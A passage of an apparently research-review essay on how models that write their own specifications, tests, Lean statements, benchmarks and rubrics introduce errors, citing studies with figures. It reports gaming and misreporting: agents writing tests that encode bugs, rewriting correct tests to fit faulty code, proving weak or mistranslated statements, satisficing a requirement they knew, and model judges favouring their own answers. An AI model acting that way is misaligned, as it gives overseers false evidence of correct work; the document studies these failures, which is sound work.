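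The more important limit for the definition loop is that people wrote the specification. The experiment measures the value of outside information and assumes it is correct. Haeri and Ghelichi also tested deliberately damaged versions of the specification. When they removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught 6 faulty drafts instead of 30. When they instead added a rule that described the fault as correct behavior, the tests still caught all 30, but only because the correct rule was still on the list. A model that had misunderstood the requirement would not have listed the correct rule.

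### Tests written after reading the code

A coding agent usually writes tests for code it has just written or read. Haeri and Ghelichi tried this with 24 faulty drafts. Without the specification, the test-writer caught 7 of them when it could not see the code and none when it could. With the specification, it caught all 24 in both cases.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, studied this on a larger scale. They used faulty and corrected versions of 318 methods (small units of code) with real bugs from open-source Java projects. Eleven models wrote tests after reading one version or the other. The researchers ran every test on both versions to distinguish tests that exposed the bug from tests that encoded it as correct behavior, passing on the faulty version and failing on the corrected one.

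When the models read the corrected code, 8.51% of their tests exposed the bug and 0.46% required the faulty behavior. When they read the faulty code, the figures were 2.98% and 3.84%. In one example, a method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if Java stored them as different types. The faulty version returned "false" for two copies of "abc", and a model wrote a test that required that result.

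These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead, but the more capable models in the study were not. Those that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from correct code also tended to write the most bug-endorsing tests from faulty code. A model that is good at working out what code does may be more likely to assume that the code is meant to do it.

### Specifications that the model writes for itself

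To counter this effect, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had each model write a description of what the code was supposed to do, in effect a small specification, and then write tests from it without the code. When the instructions also asked the model to look for mistakes before describing the code, the share of tests that encoded the bug as correct behavior fell to 1.91% and the share that exposed it rose to 4.98%. The approach worked only when the code was absent; adding a simpler description while leaving the code in view changed little.

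The researchers also read 636 of the descriptions, half from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half from Qwen3-Coder-Plus, a model from Alibaba. The bug survived in 15% of Gemini's descriptions and 21% of Qwen's, while 62% of Gemini's and 47% of Qwen's gave the correct behaviour. The rest did neither. Mistakes in the description often carried over into the tests. For Gemini, 24 of the 48 methods whose descriptions kept the bug received at least one test that asserted the buggy behaviour, compared with 19 of the other 270. This is one of the few direct measurements of errors passing from a model-written specification into tests, though here the errors started in the code and not in a client's request.

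Haeri and Ghelichi had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the rules from the ticket alone, which is closer to the case of a client's request. Tests based on these rules caught 47% of the faulty drafts, compared with 100% for the rules that people had written. For example, one function keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit. The human rules require an error if the lower limit is above the upper one, a case the faulty drafts had missed. The model's list instead had a harmless rule for when the limits are equal. The tests based on it were nearly all accurate, but none of them checked the faulty case.

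The researchers ran this comparison on the second service, where the same test-writer caught every faulty draft without any rules. The model-written specification made the tests worse, probably because the test-writer had to use one test on each of the model's rules. Asking the model to focus on errors and boundaries when it wrote the rules brought detection back to 100% but raised false alarms from 0% to 33%. The model could fill gaps in the ticket, but it sometimes filled them with requirements of its own. For example, it required a function for reading Roman numerals to reject lower-case letters, which the reference version accepts.

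Haeri and Ghelichi also had GPT-5.3-codex list requirements from the ticket, write tests for them, write the code, and revise the tests and code until the code passed. The final code was correct 72% of the time, up from 50% for first drafts. But that was no better than the result with tests written from the ticket with a reminder about edge cases, and well below the 100% with human-written rules. Letting the model revise its tests also creates a new way to hide a mistake, because it can change a correct test to match faulty code.

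A clear requirement doesn't always prevent this, because an agent may convince itself of a different reading. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe a task in which some fields of a data record had converted properly and others had failed. The agent had to repair the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted. It considered a design that did this, then chose one that could overwrite them, reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable".

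Asking the agent to review its work did little to correct such choices. On 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, succeeded 44.3% of the time. Repeated self-criticism raised this to 46.2%, as did having the model write and run a program to verify its work. Checking the work against a list of requirements made no difference. Neither increase was larger than the variation between runs.

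Wang and Zhang had more success with a different question. Before the agent wrote any code, they told it that the task's writers might revise the task, and asked where the requirements could be handled differently. The agent then reported choices that it had already accepted. Next, they told it that the task would stay as it was and asked it to check each choice again. Success rose to 50.2%, but the gain disappeared when they asked about the choices without giving the agent the role of adviser. In these cases the agent already had the information it needed to notice the problem, so this method doesn't help when only the client knows the missing information.

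A model can sometimes consult a source other than the client, such as an existing program. *SpecFirst*, a 2026 paper on building software from scratch, proposes that one agent run the program, record how it behaves, and write a specification for a coding agent. If the specification leaves something out, the coding agent can run the program itself. The specification therefore reflects the old program's behaviour, including any behaviour that its users dislike.

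### Asking the client

Someone has to supply the information missing from a request for new software. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 100 tasks from real commissions that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. An agent receives an incomplete request. Before starting work, it can question another model, which plays the client and has the complete requirements. The agent succeeds only if the finished software passes every acceptance test.

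GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6% of tasks with no client to ask, 49% after asking questions, and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between having no client and having the complete requirements. The lowest scores probably make misunderstanding look more harmful than it is, because an agent may also fail by guessing the wrong command or file format.

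Li and colleagues also measured the agent's understanding separately from its code. After the questions ended, they made two copies of the conversation. In one, the agent built the software. In the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted, so those questions could not give it hints for the build. Across nine models, the code met 86–91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, but only 34–68% of those it had explained wrongly. Asking an agent to explain the requirements can expose some mistakes before it writes any code, if someone who knows the right answers checks the explanation.

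This checking is easier in the experiment than it usually is, because the researchers told the agents to ask questions and the simulated client always had an accurate answer. Real clients change their minds and raise some requirements late. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of about 31% of the requirements that clients added after their first message came after the first quarter of the conversation. A client may also be wrong about what the users need, as the housing office was.

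Agents don't always ask for clarification, either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave five agent configurations vague instructions for running software systems. Some instructions didn't make clear which system to change, and this kind of ambiguity was the main reason the agents acted on the wrong target. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying vague goals would raise success by about 15 percentage points but would do little to stop agents from violating constraints.

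People can write the constraints down in advance, although they need prompting too. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write a short Python program with ChatGPT. One group started straight away. Another first filled in a brief template with the goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria, which reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%. The third used a longer template that also covered edge cases, forbidden behaviour and rules for breaking ties, which reduced failures by 47.2%.

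Every participant had confirmed that the program passed their own tests. Without the longer template, they still overestimated how well it would do on the hidden tests by about 23 points. The study used an old model, GPT-4o, and the hidden tests partly reflected the researchers' own view of what was plausible for each task. But it is useful evidence that people in the loop may take passed tests as a sign that nothing is missing.

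### Detailed specifications and weak tests

Even a good specification doesn't guarantee good tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed specifications for 165 open-source programs and asked for a full set of tests for each. It then ran the tests on an average of 74 altered copies of each program, each breaking one requirement. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of these faults. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and four other agents each caught less than 40%.

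The agents mostly understood the specifications. The programs they wrote from the specifications passed 82% of the reference tests. When they wrote tests from the same specifications, an average of 88% passed on the original program, as valid tests should, but the tests missed a lot.

A test can fail on a working program because the test-writer made a mistake or because the specification is incomplete, ambiguous or wrong. To separate these causes, Egashira and colleagues had agents build trial programs and tests from a draft specification. They attributed each failure to the agent's work or the specification, corrected the specification, and repeated this until fewer than 5% of the failures of generated tests came from the specification. As a further check, they let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program while it wrote tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share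 of planted faults caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear wording was not the main reason the tests missed faults.

Real documentation is much less complete than the detailed specifications. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the faults when given the detailed specification and 4.0% when given the developers' own documents. The detailed specifications also have a weakness. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the specifications and the planted faults, and they treated the existing program as correct, including any bugs it had.

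Using several models helped only a little. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 54% of the planted faults, and adding tests by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%. When all three missed a fault, the agents had often tested the feature but not the combination of inputs that would reveal the fault. For example, one search command should accept several files, but a faulty copy ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol missed this because it had tested the command with only one file.

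Programs written by agents also tend to fail when features are used together. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, and withheld tests that combined those features. The researchers supplied both sets of tests, and the specification covered everything in them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. One agent built a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because commands that worked separately failed together.

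The gap was larger for larger programs. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code length, though length explained only a fifth of the variation. Most of the failures in *SpecBench* were ordinary design mistakes, though models do sometimes satisfy tests without doing the task. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on a compiler task.

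In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents solve fewer problems when they write fewer tests, as they should if those tests catch many of their mistakes. They used four models and 500 reported problems from real software projects, changed the instructions to encourage or discourage writing new test files, and compared the results with the same models' earlier runs. The number of problems solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, with no statistically significant difference for any model. The test files also contained more commands that printed values than checks that could fail, so the agents seem to have used them largely to see what the code was doing. The agents could also run the projects' existing tests, written by people, which left less for new tests to catch.

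## Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

A program can pass thousands of tests and still fail on an input nobody tried, so when it fails, it may be unclear whether the code or the specification is at fault. But if someone proves mathematically that the program meets its specification on every valid input, and a computer checks each step, any remaining mistake must be in the specification, in the assumptions about the world or, rarely, in the checker. In Zave and Jackson's notation, the proof shows that P ⊨ S, but not that S captures R.

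Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). Its users share Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already checked in Lean. A formal specification is one written in a language like Lean, and autoformalisation is the use of a model to translate ordinary language into such a language. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement", according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

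### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a client wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. A model writes the specification "the output is in ascending order" and a program that returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of this. Adding requirements helps only when they are the right ones:

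| The specification requires | A program that meets it | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Returns an empty list | [] |
| Also, the same length as the input | Returns that many zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also, the same values as the input | Keeps one copy of each value and repeats the smallest to fill the length | [1, 1, 3] |
| Also, each value as often as in the input | Sorts the list | [1, 3, 3] |

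All four programs have valid proofs, but the first three specifications are too weak because they allow wrong outputs. A specification can also be vacuous. For example, every program meets a specification that covers only lists that are both empty and longer than one number, because no such lists exist.

A specification that requires too much is easier to notice than one that requires too little. If the specification required each number in the sorted list to be larger than the one before, no program could handle [3, 1, 3], and the attempt to prove one correct would fail. A finished proof is therefore good evidence that the specification can be met, but not that it requires enough, since weak specifications are easier to prove things about. If a developer let a model write the specifications and rewarded it for finished proofs, the model would be rewarded for writing weak specifications.

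### How often models write the wrong specification

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, had Kimi-K3 write and repair Lean specifications and programs for 3,037 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the planning and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the results. The expected outputs in the tests came from existing solutions to the exercises, and the researchers finalised the tests before Kimi-K3 wrote anything.

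Each specification had one condition for valid inputs and another for correct outputs. The output condition came in two forms. One defined a correct answer in terms that a computer can't always evaluate, and the other was a version that Lean could run on the tests. AI agents then tried to prove that the two forms agreed on every valid input. These attempts exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037 exercises, all of which had already passed the tests and the judge.

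One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, also read the files for 300 of the exercises without using a model and compared every part with the original description. The reviewer recorded an error only when there was a test case that exposed it and a corrected file that passed the tests. The reviewer found errors in 21 exercises, and a later attempt to prove the programs correct exposed an error in one more, bringing the total to 22 (7.3%). Ten of the errors were in programs rather than specifications.

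Wang and colleagues separately counted the specification errors in these 300 exercises by how they were found, including errors from the proof attempts. The reviewer alone found nine of the 14 errors, and in all nine cases the agents had already proved that the two forms of the specification agreed. The model had written the runnable form to match the other one, so if the first form was based on a misreading of the exercise, the second had the same error and the proof still succeeded. Two specifications written separately, in different languages, would have been more likely to disagree.

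Proof attempts found two errors that the reviewer had missed, and both methods found the other three. One of the two was a matter of grouping. The specification contained a line of this shape:

∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B

A reader would take this to mean that for every position i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Lean groups it as (i < n → A) ↔ B. For positions at or beyond n, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B must also hold there. The specification therefore rejected every possible output, though it looked right on the page. Reading a specification catches a wrong idea of the exercise but can miss a misplaced bracket, which a proof attempt is more likely to catch.

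The researchers also trained two smaller models to write specifications, rewarding them for agreeing with the tests. Two reviewers then checked 100 specifications that the automatic checks had accepted, without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge had decided. They found errors in ten, all of which left out a limit on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer. The conditions on outputs were correct in all ten. These mistakes were fairly mild, because the specifications were still right for every input the exercise allowed. But they were in the part that the automatic checks covered least, so a better score on those checks would be little evidence that a model makes fewer of them.

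LeetCode exercises are short and precise, with known answers. The error rates are also for specifications that had passed tests and a judge, with up to 18 rounds of repair. A model that formalises a client's vague request has none of this help, so its error rate is probably higher, but the study did not measure this.

In research mathematics, the gap can be between a paper and the code published with it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, 290 theorems had Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees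 "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that it does.

### Open problems solved in the wrong version

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of open problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, and they have become a popular target for AI systems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a library maintained by Google DeepMind, stores many of Erdős's problems in Lean. Each entry puts the Lean statement beside the English wording and leaves a gap for the proof if the problem is open.

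In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) is a discussion of the proof on the Lean community's forum. There, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement before anyone got excited. Bloom replied the same day that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version appeared in the original 1996 paper. Two later collections left out a condition, without which the problem follows quickly from a known result.

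The Lean statement was a faithful translation of something Erdős had written. If he left the condition out by accident, which Bloom called pure speculation, the mistake was in his own text, and nobody could have found it by comparing the Lean code with that text. Bloom found the difference because he knew the other source.

Problem 480 is a clearer case of a bad translation. The mathematician Baez, correcting an earlier post about AI solutions to Erdős problems, reported that Aristotle had found a trivial proof that worked only because the formal statement contained an error.

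Other results fall between a solution and a mistake. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom review an AI agent's attempts at all 353 Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures*. The agent resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. It settled two of the three parts of one remaining problem and only a variant of another. For the last problem, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved one reading and proved a second, while a third is still open. None of the nine proofs was faulty, and a count of finished proofs would have recorded nine successes.

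People who work on these problems now write or check the statements themselves. According to a participant quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the Lean proof for problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, and Bloom reviewed each of the 18 statements that a model had translated. Where Erdős had left several possible questions, Bloom chose the one closest to the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

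Their benchmark also stops a model from changing the question. The researchers keep a trusted copy of each statement where the model can't reach it. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if the statement it proves and all the underlying definitions are identical to the trusted ones. Without the check on definitions, a model could keep the wording of a conjecture and redefine one of its terms to make it trivially true. Like the sealed envelope of Armstrong and colleagues, this fixes the goal before the work starts, but it doesn't check whether the goal is the right one.

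Mis-statement is less likely when the subject matter is simple. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which a model-based agent had translated into Lean. The paper rates the risk of mis-statement as relatively low because the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. But even simple statements can be formalized wrongly. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version that uses "natural numbers" looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This version is false, so nobody could prove it, but a model could disprove it in one line and get credit on a benchmark that accepts disproofs.

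### One line of statement and 17 million lines of proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof on November 20, 2026. The Lean version has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis*, and an attempt to write the argument in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages.

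The statement is one line of Lean, which Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces from Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it requires this of every complex number s:

ζ(s) = 0 ∧ s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ∧ s ≠ 1 ⟹ Re(s) = ½

In words, the statement is that if zeta of s is zero, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

People wrote Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before any proof existed. In the note to *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, the change that first added the statement to the library, the contributor explained that it was there "just for fun". David Loeffler's original version did not exclude s = 1, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) call a somewhat embarrassing episode in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean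 normally need a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version gets an arbitrary one there as a side effect of the convention that 1/0 = 0. If that value had happened to be zero, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed this in a discussion that followed one of Buzzard's Twitter posts. A delicate calculation then showed that the value is about −0.98, so the original statement was correct only by luck. The current version excludes 1 anyway. Loeffler and Stoll warned that such an oversight could lead people to believe an AI system had settled a famous conjecture when it had settled a much easier one.

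Google DeepMind excludes a related conjecture, about the zeta functions of other number systems, from its library because the obvious one-line statement would be provably false. Mathlib's current definition of those functions returns zero in places where it shouldn't.

When Alpöge's proof appeared, the checkers therefore had a statement that others had already argued over. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the next day's checks. Dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. Using several checkers also protects against faults in Lean itself, which has had at least one soundness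 bug. Five days after the release, other people published a rewrite of 76,149 lines. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland checked the new proof against the same statements, so nobody had to settle again what the theorem was.

### Why most requirements have no such line

The one line is short because Mathlib already defines its terms. Those definitions have had a good deal of testing unrelated to the hypothesis. For example, Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function equals −½ at 0 and π²/6 at 2, values mathematicians have long known. Proofs like these would probably have failed if the definition had been wrong.

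A formal statement becomes long when Mathlib, the shared Lean library, lacks the definitions it needs. The Xena blog reports that stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, in Lean would take over 10,000 lines of missing definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that AI wrote, determine what its statement means. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

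That evidence is reasonable but one-sided, for the same reason as in the sorting example. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. A faulty definition that left a real group off the list would make the theorem false, and the proof would have failed, but one that let extra groups onto the list would only make the theorem weaker, and the proof could still succeed.

The housing office's requirement, that it does the repairs tenants report, is as short in English as the Riemann hypothesis. To formalise it, someone must decide whether a temporary patch is a repair, and whether the job is done when the plumber closes the ticket or when the tenant has hot water. No library has agreed definitions of these terms. A model could write them, and the result would be like the 5,600 lines, except that there are no old theorems about repairs to test the definitions against. The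 only comparable test is to ask tenants whether the definitions give the answers they expect in particular cases.

Some practical requirements have an agreed statement, including sorting and the formats of ISBNs and internet addresses, for which Haeri and Ghelichi used published standards. For these, a model can write the program and its proof while people check about a page of specification.

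## Benchmarks and scoring rubrics written by the models they measure

Developers use benchmarks and rubrics to judge qualities that a computer can't verify as it would a proof, such as whether a translation reads well or medical advice suits the patient. People work slowly and are expensive to hire, so developers increasingly have models write the tests, apply them, or both. This is the evaluation form of the definition loop. Researchers have mostly studied whether a test favours the model that wrote it. That question is narrower than whether the test measures what people need, but it is easier to answer because researchers can compare the results with those from tests written by other models or by people.

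### Three tests with three winners

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 test each other as translators. For each pair of languages, each model wrote 200 texts, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts scored the translations. The main results are for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from. All three models translate widely used languages almost perfectly, so there is little difference between them to rank.

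The table shows each translator's average rank on each test, where 1 is best.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on the test it wrote, and Claude came last on the other two. Someone choosing a translator would pick a different model depending on which test they used, and at most one of those choices can be right.

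Xu and colleagues define a model's self-bias as its rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests:

bias(M) = θ(M, M) − [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ θ(M, O)

θ(M, O) is the rank of model M on model O's test, n is the number of models, and the sum runs over every model except M. Low ranks are good, so a negative value means that the model favours itself. For Claude, the calculation is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.550.

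A model might favour itself when it writes the texts, when it scores the translations, or both. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, the researchers replaced the models' scores with those of MetricX-QE, a separate translation metric.

| Model | Bias when it wrote the texts | Bias when it also scored the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.294 |
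| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.550 |

The bias was significantly larger for all three models when they also did the scoring. Most of Claude's bias appeared only when Claude scored the answers, while most of GPT's was present before scoring. An outside judge would therefore have helped a lot with Claude's test but only a little with GPT's.

These figures compare each model's rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. A model that ranks itself too high pushes the others down on its test, which makes them look self-biased even if they are fair. Suppose three models are equally good, so that a fair test gives each an average rank of 2. Two of them write fair tests, but the third ranks itself 1 and the others 2.5. Each fair model then gets a bias of 2 − (2 + 2.5) / 2 = −0.25. The three real tests produced three different winners, so at least two of them were misleading,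 but the exact bias of each model is less certain.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports a similar result, using human experts' scores for comparison. Models gave higher scores than the experts did to feedback the models had written, and lower scores to feedback from teaching assistants.

### Why a model does well on its own texts

Part of the bias arises because models avoid writing text they can't translate well. Xu and colleagues originally asked the models to write each text together with its translation. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts this way, its translations had an average error score of 2.73. When it wrote only the Bemba texts, the error score rose to 8.49. The difference was much smaller for GPT and Claude.

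The bias remained when the models wrote only the texts, because each model also writes in patterns it handles well. A model's texts were more like each other, even on unrelated topics, than like another model's texts. Some texts got stuck repeating the same phrases, including 22.3% of Gemini's, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. The model that wrote a repetitive text translated it better than the other models did.

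To test whether this sameness caused the bias, the researchers compared each model's 50 least varied texts with its 50 most varied, using MetricX-QE as the judge. With the most varied texts, the bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to 0.045, close to zero, for Claude.

If sameness is the cause, the bias should be smaller in languages that a model writes well, and it mostly was. Gemini showed no bias in Kurdish (0.005), perhaps because models have more Kurdish text to learn from than Bemba, Aymara or Luo. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the bias never exceeded 0.15. On open-ended chat questions in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but GPT's was still about −0.2. Newer models that write Bemba better may therefore favour themselves less in it, but the bias may not disappear.

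Self-bias also matters less when the models differ greatly in quality. All three models' tests in Bemba ranked three weaker models with downloadable weights in the same order, with Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third. A strong model's test can therefore rank much weaker models reliably, but it can't be trusted to compare the strong model with close rivals, which is often the comparison a buyer cares about.

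### Wrong answer keys

Mathematics questions, unlike translation tasks, have answer keys. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks, with answers, for mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning. They divided each model's score by the average score of a set of reference models. Self-bias was this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on a human-written benchmark, so here a positive number means the model favours itself. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written mathematics benchmark would typically score about 10% above average on its own.

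To find the cause, the researchers changed one factor at a time. When a model reworded the human mathematics questions in its own style, it gained an advantage of about 0.02. Choosing the topics gave it a similar advantage. When the questions stayed the same but the model supplied the answer key, the advantage was 0.09. The model makes the same mistakes in the key and in the test, so it gets marks for them. A better model loses marks for correct answers wherever the key is wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, which stood in for human annotators, rated an average of 87.7% of the answers in the mathematics keys as correct. By that estimate, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only about 88%.

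The proposed remedy is to have several models work together. They pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and look at each other's answers before settling the answer key. In mathematics, these steps reduced self-bias only slightly, from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the models' benchmarks into one reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the benchmarks that agreed best with the merged one reduced it to 0.014. Scores on the final benchmark also matched scores on the human one more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 instead of 0.79. The process used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

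Merging works partly because each model writes only a fraction of the questions. It can't remove a mistake that all the models make, and models from different companies share some errors. Weighting models by agreement could make these shared mistakes worse, because the only model that is right would get the least weight. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, warns that agreement among model judges isn't enough to validate them.

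### Models as judges of their own answers

A rubric splits a judgement into yes-or-no criteria, which ought to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 models as judges on three benchmarks. None of the judges wrote the criteria, so any bias came from the scoring. A program can check the criteria in IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and in LiveCodeBench, which has tests for code. In HealthBench, doctors wrote the criteria for judging medical conversations.

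The researchers counted how often each judge passed an answer on a criterion the answer had failed. They divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, including 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its overall accuracy did not reveal this favouritism. On IFEval's simpler instructions, all but one judge had a ratio above 1, but the difference was significant for only two.

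GPT-5's self-preference could come from a blind spot rather than favoritism if it misreads a problem the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it. To test whether GPT-5's mistakes were simply harder to spot, the researchers grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had scored them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This suggests that its mistakes weren't just hard for judges in general to spot, but they could still be especially hard for GPT-5.

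On HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, relative to how it scored other models. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, overrated its own by nearly 11 points, and two larger Gemma models overrated Gemma 3 4B's answers by 3 and 4 points. Llama models, from Meta, did not strongly favor their own answers or each other's. These figures are less certain than those for code, because the researchers had no doctors' verdicts on the answers and used the majority vote of five models instead.

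On HealthBench, favouritism also varied with the kind of criterion. It was lower for criteria about accuracy or following instructions, and higher for criteria about communication and emergency referrals and for negative criteria, which deduct points for a fault. Judges showed much less favouritism when they applied yes-or-no criteria than when they picked the better of two answers.

A majority vote of models from five families reduced favouritism without eliminating it, as did dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed. But dropping criteria could remove some of the hardest and most important questions, such as whether a reply should have sent the patient to hospital. When a program can check a criterion, it is better to use the program than a judge. Programs can rarely check tone or harm, including in the safety evaluations that some developers score with their own models.

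### Rubrics that leave out the main point

A model that judges answers by criteria it wrote itself can apply them perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already said which was better. They chose difficult pairs, in which the worse answer was often longer, neater or more confident. Each model judge then picked an answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with one written by people. Guessing would be right half the time.

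| Judge | Correct with no rubric | With its own rubric | With a human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven AI judges did 22 to 28 points better with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Extra computing helped little, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 self-written rubrics than with 4. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75% of the time with just two criteria from the human rubric, compared with 58% with its own full rubric.

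In two examples, the user's request was flawed and the model's rubric left out the need to address the flaw. One user asked for code to convert every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the answer to say so and define a subset it could handle. The model's rubric required coverage of "all cases", so the honest answer failed and one that falsely claimed to cover everything passed. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so an answer that made up a rate of 3% scored higher than one that asked for it.

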